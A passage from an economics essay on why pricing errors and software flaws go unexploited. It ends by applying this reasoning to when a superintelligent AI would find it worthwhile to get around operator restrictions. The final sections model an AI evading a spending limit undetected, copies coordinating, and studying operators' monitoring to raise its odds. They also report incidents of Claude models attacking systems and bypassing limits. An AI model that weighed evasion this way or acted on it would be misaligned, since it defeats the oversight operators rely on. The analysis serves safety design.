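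As Gromb and Vayanos explain, this extreme result is fragile. A trader who could wait forever would buy the asset whenever it was cheap and collect the $5. Later work found that the result also disappears if prices can't fall below zero or if borrowing is limited. The more modest conclusion, that price swings deter traders who can't wait, holds up better and fits the price gaps in dual-listed companies such as Royal Dutch and Shell.

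Other traders wait on purpose. In papers from 2002 and 2003, Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier considered a mispricing that no trader has enough capital to correct alone. The traders discover it one after another, and none knows how many others already have.

Suppose a share is overpriced by 20 percent, and betting against it costs 1 percent a month. A trader who bets now makes 17 percent if enough others join her after three months, but loses 4 percent if they take two years. She may do better to wait until she thinks the others are about to act, though if she waits too long, the price will fall without her. Because the others are making the same calculation, an error can last long after enough traders know about it to correct it.

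A public event can end the delay by giving everyone the same moment to act. This may partly explain why prices moved so sharply when a company announced a date for handing over its shares in a subsidiary.

### A gap in the currency market since 2008

Someone with dollars to lend for a year can lend them directly, or change them into euros, lend the euros, and sign a forward contract today that fixes the rate for changing them back. Covered interest parity is the rule that both methods should pay the same, because both turn dollars now into a known number of dollars in a year.

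Suppose the interest rate is 2 percent on dollars and zero on euros, and a euro costs $1. The forward price of a euro should then be $1.02. If it is $1.0224, a trader can borrow $1 million, change it into €1 million, lend the euros at zero interest and sell them forward for $1,022,400. She repays $1,020,000 and keeps $2,400. She fixes every price on the first day, so movements in the exchange rate can't reduce her profit.

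That gap of 0.24 percentage points is realistic. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that three-month gaps between the dollar and ten other major currencies averaged this much from 2010 to 2016, after being close to zero in the years before the financial crisis. The gap for five-year yen contracts was about 0.9 points at the end of 2015.

The risk that a borrower might default does not fully explain the profit from the trade. Du and colleagues tested this with fully secured loans and with bonds guaranteed by the German government. In several currencies with low interest rates, they still found an average profit of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year after trading costs.

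Shleifer and Vishny's model doesn't explain this well either, because the gap also appears in trades that last a day or a week, which leaves little time for investors to panic. Du and colleagues attribute it mainly to rules that regulators introduced after the crisis, which require banks to fund part of their total assets with shareholders' money, however safe the assets are. Say a bank needs $3 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, and shareholders expect to earn 8 percentage points more than the bank's lenders do. The trade then costs an extra 24 cents per $100, which cancels the 0.24-point gap and leaves the bank with no net gain, even though the gross gain is certain.

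The timing of the gaps supports this explanation. Many banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. The gap on one-week contracts jumps exactly a week before that date, when new contracts start to appear in the report, and the gap on one-month contracts jumps exactly a month before. Three-month contracts appear in a quarterly report whenever a bank signs them, so their gap shows no such jump. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern.

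Customer demand opens the gap that banking rules keep banks from closing. Many of these customers are foreign institutions that own American assets and want protection against a fall in the dollar. Huang, Krohn and Sushko (2025), in *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage*, report that this protection became more expensive when US interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023. Japanese life insurers cut the share of their dollar assets that they protected from roughly 60 to 40 percent. The dollars that US and European banks supplied to non-banks through currency contracts fell from about $1 trillion in 2021 to as little as $600 billion in late 2024. The gap narrowed, apparently because demand fell, and banks probably did less arbitrage as a result.

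The gap hasn't closed. *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege* (Du, Keerati and Schreger, 2025) measures it with the interest rates that replaced Libor, the old interbank benchmark, which relied on banks' own estimates and included some default risk. The gaps remained substantial and were generally larger than those measured with Libor, so flaws in the old benchmark hadn't created them. *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve* (Borner and Sorg, 2026) finds a persistent gap for the Swiss franc too, although the distortions around reporting dates have weakened since 2022. The paper notes that this weakening is consistent with recent changes in regulation.

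Accominotti, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Covered Interest Parity*, assembled daily prices going back to 1921 and found that the gaps were too small to matter only from the mid-1990s to 2006. Economists used to regard the period since 2008 as the exception. Some had missed the older gaps because they overestimated trading costs. When Accominotti and colleagues applied one of the older methods to recent data, even the gaps since 2008 almost disappeared.

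In the quiet years, banks could also use their own models to set some of their capital requirements and keep many assets off their balance sheets. From 1988 to 1995, when the rules were tighter, gaps widened at the end of each quarter by about 0.07 points more than in other years before 2008. The data for the 1920s and 1930s are less reliable because lending in different countries carried different risks. But the evidence from later decades makes it much harder to attribute the gap to a single crisis.

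## What happens to small gains when exploiting them gets cheaper

As pricing gaps have become cheaper to exploit, they have shrunk in some markets, while in others they are as large as ever but don't last as long. In the currency market, for example, they were smallest between the mid-1990s and 2006, when looser rules let banks trade against them cheaply.

### The same gain in less time

The S&P 500 is an index of large American companies. Investors can bet on it through a futures contract that trades in Chicago or a fund whose shares trade in New York. When the price jumps in Chicago, the New York price takes a moment to catch up. A fast enough trader can buy the fund, sell the futures and keep the difference.

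*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) studies arbitrage from 2005 to 2011 between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. About a thousand opportunities arose each day, worth around $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011.

Trading firms had spent heavily to get faster. One company laid a nearly straight cable between the two cities for an estimated $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions reports that firms paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

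Yet the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed, with the median staying at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell mostly because prices moved more in some periods than in others, and each price jump creates a new opportunity.

The firms were competing on speed rather than price, so the gain didn't shrink. Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at posted prices, is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.00 when news from Chicago raises their value to $100.05. The market maker sends a message to withdraw the offer, while several other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and if a buy order arrives first, the firm that sent it makes $50. A faster firm wins more often, but it never has to offer more than $100.00.

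Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold an auction every second or so instead. Firms that had all seen the same news would then have to outbid one another, which would raise the price to about $100.05. Being a millisecond faster would help only when the news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, so with one auction a second, that advantage would be worth a thousandth of what it is now.

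Under the existing rules, the gross gain remains, but firms spend much of it competing for it. If ten equally fast firms share $75 million a year, each can spend up to $7.5 million a year on cables and computers before it loses money. Ordinary investors pay for this equipment, because market makers charge more for trading to cover what they lose in these races.

Even in 2005, a person could not take these gains, because they disappeared in less time than a blink, which lasts about 400 milliseconds. Over a minute or longer, the two prices moved together almost perfectly. Over one millisecond, their median correlation in 2011 was below 0.01. The prices were therefore efficient relative to someone at a keyboard but not relative to the fastest firms. Some delay will always remain, because light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York.

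### Races for two pounds

Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeeded, so researchers can't tell whether anyone else was trying to make the same trade. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

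Traders raced about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, and nine in ten were worth no more than about £7. About 20 percent of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up about 22 percent of all trading in the 100 largest companies, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

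So some of the world's most sophisticated traders compete for gains of £2, but not many firms do. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made 87 percent of the losing attempts.

### How many uses pay for the equipment

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, however often it uses what it bought. To break even, it needs

number of uses = fixed cost ÷ (gain per use − cost per use).

Suppose a trading system costs £5 million, and each race it wins brings in £2 but costs £1.50 in fees and other expenses. The firm keeps 50p a race, so it has to win 10 million races to break even. The table shows how this number changes with the system's cost and the cost per race.

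| Cost of the system | Cost per race | Races needed at £2 each |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £1.50 | 10 million |
| £5 million | £1.00 | 5 million |
| £500,000 | £1.50 | 1 million |
| £500,000 | £1.95 | 10 million |
| Any amount | £2.00 or more | No number is enough |

NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) puts the number of races in these 350 shares at about 71,000 a day. At that rate, a firm that wins a fifth of them reaches ten million wins and recovers its £5 million in just under three years, ignoring what it spends on the races it loses. A firm that wins one in a hundred needs about 56 years. This could explain why so few firms dominate, since the equipment pays for itself only if a firm uses it constantly.

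Once a firm owns the system, the £5 million no longer affects its decisions. It will race for a gain of £1.60 because that leaves 10p after expenses. Nobody would build such a system just to earn 10p at a time, though. A gain of £1.40 isn't worth taking even when the system is already running.

The same rule applies to research. The trader was right not to spend $25,000 to earn $21,000, but if the same research had worked equally well for a second share, she would have made a $17,000 profit. Whether a small gain is worth taking can therefore depend more on how often it comes up than on its size, and this will matter for an AI that keeps running into the same restriction.

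### Patterns that weaken after publication

Investors can find some trading strategies with very little research of their own, because economists regularly publish patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, checked what happened next to 97 patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it favoured most and selling short the fifth it favoured least.

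They compared the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. The comparison helps separate three explanations for a pattern, as the table shows.

| If the pattern was | Return before publication, on new data | Return after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the original data | Disappears | Stays at zero |
| Fair pay for some risk | Stays the same | Stays the same |
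| A mispricing that readers can correct cheaply | Stays the same | Disappears |
| **What happened on average** | **Falls by 26%** | **Falls by 58%** |

None of the three explanations fits by itself. Luck can explain at most the 26 percent fall, since some traders probably heard about the patterns and began trading on them before publication. That leaves at least another 32 points for the effect of publication. The average pattern earned about 7 percent a year in the original studies' data and about 3 percent after publication.

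Other evidence also suggests that readers traded on the published patterns. After a pattern was published, people traded the shares involved more, and short sellers increasingly chose the ones expected to do badly based on the pattern. The returns from published patterns also began to rise and fall together, as they would if the same investors were using several patterns at once.

The surviving return was larger for patterns in thinly traded shares, or in shares with a lot of risk that traders could not hedge. Publication saves a trader the cost of discovering a pattern, but not the cost of trading on it or the risk of holding the shares, so part of a mispricing can remain. Some of the remaining return may also be fair compensation for risk, or may exist because investors were slow to read the journals. Slow reading is unlikely to explain all of it, because McLean and Pontiff followed the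 average pattern for 13 years after publication.

These gains shrank, while the gains from the S&P 500 races didn't shrink but lasted less time. One likely reason is that traders have weeks or months to act on a published pattern, so they compete on price. Each purchase raises the price for the next buyer, just as the trader's own purchases raised the price of her share from $10 to $12. In the races, the first firm takes the whole gain at the old price, and the next price jump creates another gain.

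### Betting markets that don't add up

Polymarket is a betting exchange on which a YES share pays $1 if a given event happens. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and their YES shares cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. A trader can buy all three for 95 cents and be sure of collecting $1.

Prices in different markets can also be inconsistent with each other. A football team can't be more likely to win by at least two goals than to win at all. If a YES share in "wins by at least two goals" costs 55 cents and a YES share in "wins" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy YES in "wins" for 50 cents and NO in "wins by at least two goals" for 45 cents. She has spent 95 cents and will receive at least $1 whatever the score, and $2 if the team wins by exactly one goal.

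*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from these two kinds of arbitrage in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. The number of combinations to check for such opportunities grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues narrowed the search to markets with similar subjects and dates, then used a language model to identify the logical connections between them. Traders could do the same, so AI should make pricing errors between markets much easier to find.

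Finding an error doesn't guarantee the profit. The trader has to buy each share separately, and the price of the next may move before she gets it. She may also have to wait a long time to be paid. If the election is six months away, the 95 cents earns about 5 percent in half a year. But if the three shares cost 99 cents and the election is a year away, she would do better to leave her money in a bank.

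Polymarket has removed the wait for some of these trades but not others, so comparing the two kinds can help show how much waiting matters. With three candidates, A, B and C, a NO share in A plus a NO share in B will always pay the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C. If C wins, each side is worth $2, and if C loses, each is worth $1. The exchange lets traders convert the two NO shares into the cash and the YES share at any time before the election, but it doesn't let them convert in the opposite direction.

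Suppose the two NO shares cost 60 and 65 cents, and a YES share in C sells for 30 cents. The trader spends $1.25, converts the NO shares into $1 and a YES share in C, and sells that share, which leaves her with $1.30. She makes 4 percent within seconds and can use the money again. If a chance like this came up every week, she could earn 4 percent twenty-six times while the trader with the three YES shares waited six months to earn 5 percent once.

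*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) tests whether this difference affects prices, using Polymarket orders reconstructed for sampled hours in April and May 2026. Pricing errors that traders could correct by converting were much rarer than those that required them to wait, and seemed to disappear faster, though the evidence on timing is limited.

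In a separate set of 259 million trades up to the end of 2025, they traced about $1.12 million in arbitrage profit. Traders made $1.086 million of it through conversion and only $32,000 by holding complete sets until settlement. (The total is far below the $40 million partly because they used narrower criteria, such as counting a conversion only if the trader had acquired the shares within about ten seconds beforehand.) So nearly all the profit came from the errors that were hardest to find at any given moment. An error may survive for a long time because few people want to tie up their money to correct it.

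The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of error, so it is plausible, though not proven, that the converter caused the difference. People may also tend to misprice YES shares in one direction for other reasons. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype that converts in the missing direction too. If Polymarket adopted it and the long-lasting errors became rare, the case that the converter was the cause would be much stronger.

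### Why most known software flaws go unused

Criminals can gain from flaws in widely used software. Earlier research described in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) found that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, although security specialists often assume that attackers will sooner or later use every serious flaw they can. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, which used records from 2009 to 2012, found that less than 10 percent of the exploited flaws drew more than 90 percent of the attacks.

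*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average. Suppose an attack costs $1 for each person targeted, and one person in a thousand would lose $500 to it. The attacker would collect an average of 50 cents per person and lose money, because there is no cheap way to identify the profitable victims. If automation cut the cost to 10 cents per person, the same attack would make a profit of 40 cents per person.

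Allodi and colleagues add a fixed cost. Before attackers can use a flaw on a large scale, someone has to build a tool for it, which takes time and expertise. The tool then becomes less valuable as owners fix their machines. In their model,

machines still exposed = N × θ × e^(−λt),

where N is the number of machines, θ is the fraction with the flaw, λ is the rate at which owners install the fix and *t* is the time since the attacks began.

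Now suppose an attacker has a new tool that will bring in $100,000 over its lifetime, and that the number of machines exposed to it halves every two months. A second flaw affects the same machines, and their owners won't start fixing it until someone uses it. A tool for the second flaw would also be worth $100,000 by itself, but on the first day it would add nothing, because the attacker can already reach all those machines. After two months the old tool would bring in only another $50,000, so replacing it would add $50,000. If the new tool costs $50,000 to build, the attacker has no reason to build it before then. If AI reduces the cost to $10,000, replacing the old tool starts to pay after about nine days.

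This model predicts that attackers will usually exploit just one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to use, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues found support for all three predictions in two million records of attacks collected by the security company Symantec. The model is about criminals who attack large numbers of machines. A group with one valuable target may be willing to build a tool it will use only once.

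Unused software flaws can also accumulate more easily than unused mispricings. A trader who exploits a wrong price helps to correct it by buying or selling, but a flaw that an attacker exploits stays open until somebody fixes the software, and the flaws that nobody attacks may get fixed last.

### Twice as many flaws in 2026

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new ones entered the public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the security firm that counted them, says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

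Attackers have exploited very few of these flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws for the year by then, or about 1.4 percent. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also gives a share of 1.4 percent for the first half of the year, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers were known to have found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14. The work-averse model would predict something like this, because another flaw in a program that attackers can already break into adds little to what they earn.

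Some software maintainers now act as though attackers are unlikely to exploit minor flaws. Since October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have asked people to publicly report flaws of low and medium severity, because the maintainers are overwhelmed with reports and more people can help in the open. This policy would be reckless if attackers exploited every flaw they heard about.

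The number of exploited flaws is growing fast because it is a steady 1.4 percent of a fast-growing total. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of 2026, about 80 a month. If it counted the same way afterwards, the rate from July to mid-November was nearly 200 a month.

The percentage is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not divide one by the other. More organisations can now add flaws to the public records, so the total can rise without any change in the software or in what attackers do. Attackers have also had little time to use a flaw that entered the records in October.

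Other counts of exploited flaws have risen too. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Google reported that exploitation grew by almost 100 percent, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Security companies sell protection against these attacks and use different counting methods, but they agree that exploitation has increased.

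Attackers are also exploiting published flaws sooner. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from about 29 to 23 percent. If AI were mainly helping attackers discover secret flaws, we might expect that share to rise. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher similarly says that AI has so far helped research into flaws more than their exploitation.

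Attackers wait the least when researchers have already published a demonstration that a flaw is usable, which saves part of the cost of building a tool. Cornelißen cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that 88 percent of attacks involving a public demonstration began within 48 hours of its release. Those flaws may have been unusually attractive to begin with, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole difference between two days and 80. But if AI can build a working tool as cheaply as an attacker can now copy one, many more flaws could become worth using within days.

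## Which frictions would hold back a superintelligent agent

Instrumental efficiency concerns an option's net gain, which is what remains of the gross gain after subtracting what the agent spends and risks to get it. An AI that leaves a small gain alone because pursuing it would cost more than it brings in hasn't made a mistake, just as an attacker hasn't when ignoring a software flaw for the same reason. If getting around a spending limit would bring an AI an extra $10,000 but cost it $12,000, the AI does better by complying, even though it passes up the $10,000.

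Friction can change which option is best for an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent overlooked a better one. If an AI passes up a gain because friction makes it not worth pursuing, designers can't count on the AI to miss other gains. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will defeat a restriction needs to argue that doing so would be worthwhile for it, as well as within its ability.

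AI researchers have long used a similar standard for agents with limited computing power. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian reject perfect rationality as a goal for AI because no real system could achieve it, and propose bounded optimality instead. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Such an agent passes up many gains because it has better uses for its time.

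### When a small gain is worth the risk

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss − cost > 0.

The gain is what success adds, the loss is what failure takes away, and the cost is what the agent gives up whether it succeeds or fails. The agent's own preferences determine all three, and the value of complying is set to zero.

In the paperclip factory example, the spending limit reduces output by 0.1 percent. If a year's output counts as 1, the AI gains 0.001 by defeating the limit for a year. If the operators would shut the factory for a year after catching the AI, it loses 1 by getting caught. Even if the attempt uses no resources, *p*, the chance of defeating the limit without being caught, has to exceed about 99.9 percent for the attempt to be worthwhile. If *p* is 0.9999, the attempt is worthwhile as long as it uses less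 than about 0.0009 of a year's output.

The chance of success that the AI needs depends heavily on how much it could lose.

| Loss if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed if the attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (nine hours of output) | 50% |
| 0.01 (four days) | 90.9% |
| 0.1 (five weeks) | 99.0% |
| 1 (a year) | 99.90% |
| 10 (ten years) | 99.99% |

The risk of a large loss can deter an AI from bypassing a restriction when it would gain little by doing so, but not when it is nearly certain to succeed.

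The economists who studied limits to arbitrage weren't writing about AI, so the counterparts in the next table are inferences by analogy.

| Friction for traders | Likely counterpart for an AI | Effect of greater ability | What could keep it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade may fail | The attempt may fail or the operators may notice it | Makes failure less likely | Checks that the AI can't predict |
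| Fees and holding costs | Computing, time and upkeep | Lowers most costs | Physical limits and slow outside processes |
| Investors may withdraw money | Operators may withdraw computing or access | Helps the AI find resources elsewhere | Operators' control of the hardware |
| Traders can't coordinate | Copies of the AI can't coordinate | Helps copies predict one another | Separate memories and short tasks |
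| Research is expensive | Searching for a method is expensive | Lowers the cost, sometimes very slowly | Problems with no fast solution |

### Risk and running costs

In Gromb and Vayanos's model, risk keeps prices wrong only if traders are risk-averse. An AI that values every paperclip equally is not risk-averse, so it would give up a guaranteed 100 paperclips for an even chance of 201 or none. Many people would refuse a similar bet with their savings. Uncertainty alone would not deter this AI, because it would consider only the average loss, which is (1 − *p*) × loss in the condition for acting.

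An AI that only has to fill an order for 900,000 paperclips, and is nearly sure to do so, has no reason to take any risk to make more. How strongly risk restrains an AI therefore depends on its goals as well as its intelligence.

An AI's goals also determine what counts as a loss, so the chance of harming other people holds it back only if it cares enough about them or about how others will respond. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Researchers edited the record of one incident to give Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think its surroundings were real. The model still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was more likely.

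Running costs are a weaker protection. If the factory's annual output is worth $10 million, the AI can spend up to about $9,000 on an attempt with a 99.99 percent chance of success. Claude Opus 5.5's research runs in *TasteVal* cost an average of $282, so $9,000 would pay for about 30 of them. More efficient software and cheaper chips would let the AI do more with the same money.

Some frictions would slow an AI however fast it thinks, because it has to wait for others to act. For example, a bank may take days to approve a new account. An AI may also have to keep doing work to maintain its plan, much as a short seller pays to borrow shares for as long as she keeps her position. An AI that secretly uses a second account has to keep its records consistent every month, and each month gives an auditor another chance to notice.

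### Operators who can withdraw resources

Shleifer and Vishny's traders depend on investors who may take their money back, and an AI similarly depends on its operators for computing, electricity and access to other systems. Operators do sometimes withdraw these. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes pauses in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

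By the time of the Axios report, Anthropic had resumed most of the training it had paused. The companies probably paused to investigate rather than to deter their models, but the pauses were too short to deter much anyway. The factory would lose about 0.038 of a year's output in two weeks without production. If that were the only penalty, defeating the spending limit would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 97.5 percent, leaving aside other downsides. The loss would reach 1 only if the operators were willing to go without the AI's work for a year and the AI believed they were.

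Investors can also see when they have lost money, whereas operators learn about a breach only if their monitoring reveals it. Otherwise, the breach may look like good work. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples, a trader's funds grow by 1.2 percent for every 1 percent she earns. If operators similarly gave more computing to whichever system produced the most, an AI that secretly defeated its spending limit would get slightly more computing. Dependence on operators for computing could therefore encourage undetected breaches, even though it discourages detectable ones.

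Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to react more strongly to losses when traders differ a lot in ability, because a loss is then better evidence that a trader lacks skill. Similarly, operators would probably cut off an AI sooner if they knew that some systems were untrustworthy but couldn't tell which. This would restrain the AI only while it needed its operators. Once it had secured its own supply of computing, it would be like a trader with a large fortune of her own, who needn't worry about withdrawals. A restriction on acquiring resources therefore also protects other restrictions, so an AI could gain much more by defeating it than the resources alone are worth.

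### Copies of the same AI

Traders might avoid shortages of capital if there were enough of them. Shleifer and Vishny imagine a huge number of tiny traders who together correct a wrong price, each betting so little that risk and borrowing limits hardly matter. But Shleifer and Vishny object that millions of small traders don't have the specialised knowledge to spot the error. Copies of an AI could all have that knowledge, so the objection wouldn't apply to them.

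But copies may not be able to divide up the risk as the tiny traders do. Suppose 1,000 copies each run a factory, and each has a 99.99 percent chance of getting around its spending limit unnoticed. If discovery closes only that copy's factory for a year, the attempt is worthwhile. But if a single discovery closes all 1,000 factories for a year, and every copy cares about their total output, the possible loss is 1,000 times as large, and each copy needs a chance of success above 99.9999 percent. If they all tried anyway, the operators would have about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one.

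Operators can therefore make this friction much stronger by restricting every copy when one commits a breach. The policy works less well on copies that care only about their own factories, since each would ignore the harm to the others.

Once one copy finds a way around the limit, it may also be able to tell the other 999, so that one search replaces 1,000. It isn't clear that the copies would cooperate, though. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their learning agents can settle into any joint behaviour that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself. Agents that meet the same standard of rationality may therefore end up cooperating fully or only a little.

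Each incident in Anthropic's September assessment involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents. That is weak evidence about what copies would do if they had more to gain by working together.

Short-lived copies may have a harder time with long plans. Gromb and Vayanos describe work by James Dow and Gary Gorton, who found that holding costs can have an unusually large effect when a series of short-term traders has to bear them. An AI whose copies each stop at the end of a task might face a similar problem, because each copy would have to rely on its successors to finish what it started. If a plan needs ten handovers and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 35 percent chance of succeeding. Separate memories would make handovers harder, but a capable copy might predict what its successors will do, since they run the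 same program.

### The cost of searching

Before an AI can defeat a restriction, it has to find a way to do it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 how an agent should decide whether to keep thinking. In their theory, which Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises, the value of a computation is

expected improvement in the choice − cost of the computation.

The agent keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, then takes the option that looks best. A computation that can't change the agent's choice isn't worth any time or resources. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this principle to language models.

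Suppose an AI has a plan to get around the spending limit. The plan gains 0.001 if it is sound and loses 0.01 if it is flawed, and the two are equally likely. On average the plan loses 0.0045, so without further thought the AI should comply with the limit. It can also run checks on the plan, each of which is right 80 percent of the time. One favourable check raises the chance that the plan is sound to 80 percent, but the plan is worth carrying out only if that chance is above 90.9 percent. Two favourable checks raise it to 94 percent. If the AI runs a second check whenever the first is favourable, and carries out the plan only when both are, its average result rises by 0.00012 before counting the resources used for checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if each check lowers the result by less than 0.00008.

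An AI that looked only one step ahead would never start a search if the first check couldn't change its choice. Hay, Russell and colleagues prove in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that this short-sighted rule never makes an agent think for too long, but it often makes the agent stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a better rule, which values each computation on the assumption that the agent will also choose its later ones well. A more capable AI may therefore run searches that a simpler one would dismiss as not worth the computation.

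Small gains do limit how much searching is sensible. Hay and colleagues prove that, for an agent that searches optimally,

average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of each computation.

Perfect information about whether its plan was sound would be worth 0.0005 to the AI, because half the time it would allow the AI to gain 0.001. The AI should run no more than ten checks on average if each costs 0.00005, and none if each costs more than 0.0005. But if computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the limit rises from ten checks to 10,000.

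The limit applies only to the average. If a favourable check is followed by an unfavourable one, the AI is as uncertain as when it began, so it may be right to continue. In rare cases it will use more resources on thinking than the whole decision is worth. An AI's long deliberation over a tiny gain therefore doesn't show that it is behaving irrationally.

The effort of searching differs from the other frictions because it can leave an AI inefficient relative to someone who already knows the answer, like the driver who knows the shortcut. Her knowledge wouldn't help the AI avoid a fee or a risk.

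### Searches that may be too long for anyone

Some searches might require too much computation even for a superintelligence. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. As of December 2026, no one has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists expect that they differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but very hard to find.

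Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that such difficulty lets pricing errors persist. He considers strategies that use the recent pattern of price rises and falls to decide whether to hold a share. With one share, a trader can quickly find the best strategy by looking up what usually followed each pattern. With many shares and a limited budget, she must also choose the most profitable combination she can afford. This is the knapsack problem, and a fast method that solved every case of it would prove that P equals NP. Maymin assumes that traders consider longer patterns as the price record grows, so unless P equals NP, the search eventually becomes too large for all of them combined to complete.

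He illustrates this with a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers. Its reported returns were −6.56 percent for 1927–1940, 3.65 percent for 1941–1965 and 5.10 percent for 1965–1989, while the share database grew from 125,000 entries to 1.75 million. The pattern fits his prediction, but the results of one strategy in three periods can't separate the effect of more data from the effects of everything else that changed.

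The knapsack problem is also a weak obstacle in practice, because fast methods can come within any chosen percentage of the best answer. Maymin accepts that approximations work well for many problems, but points out that a single profitable strategy they miss could be very valuable to traders. For an AI making one choice, a plan within 0.1 percent of the best is nearly as good. But the AI's gain from defeating the spending limit could also be just 0.1 percent, so hard problems could make it miss gains of this size.

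Some economists use a weaker definition of efficiency, under which people search for patterns only until finding another would cost as much as it earned. Maymin replies that students and hobbyists will search further, because what they learn makes the cost of searching zero or even negative. An AI could be in a similar position if its computers would otherwise sit idle, or if training had given it a preference for exploring.

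Even a free search takes time. If an AI has to try every combination of a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin's result and presents its conclusion as a computational version of Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox. But in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, when research is already cheap, cutting its cost to a tenth also cuts the remaining error to about a tenth. Greater ability can thus quickly remove some search frictions but barely affect others.

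Even deciding what to think about can be hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that dividing thinking time among several options can be as hard as any problem in NP. Oesterheld and colleagues add that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on every possible problem. Every real agent will therefore miss some gains.

Designers can't conclude that a superintelligent agent will fail to find a particular solution just because that type of problem is hard in general. If P and NP are different, no program can quickly solve every large case of the hardest problems in NP, but the barrier around one AI is a single case and may be easy to solve. People face the same hard searches, so they will rarely know an answer that the AI can't find. The main exceptions are people who made the puzzle themselves, such as someone who chose a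 lock's combination.

### One investment that pays for many acts

A friction that seems strong when designers consider one act at a time may be weak over many acts. Suppose again that the factory would lose a year's output if the AI were discovered. If the AI has a 99.8 percent chance of getting around the limit unnoticed, each attempt loses about 0.001 of a year's output on average. But by using 0.005 once to study the operators' monitoring, the AI can raise its chance to 99.99 percent. Each attempt then gains about 0.0009, so the AI recovers its investment after six attempts. Trading firms reason the same way when they build expensive equipment to win races worth £2 each.

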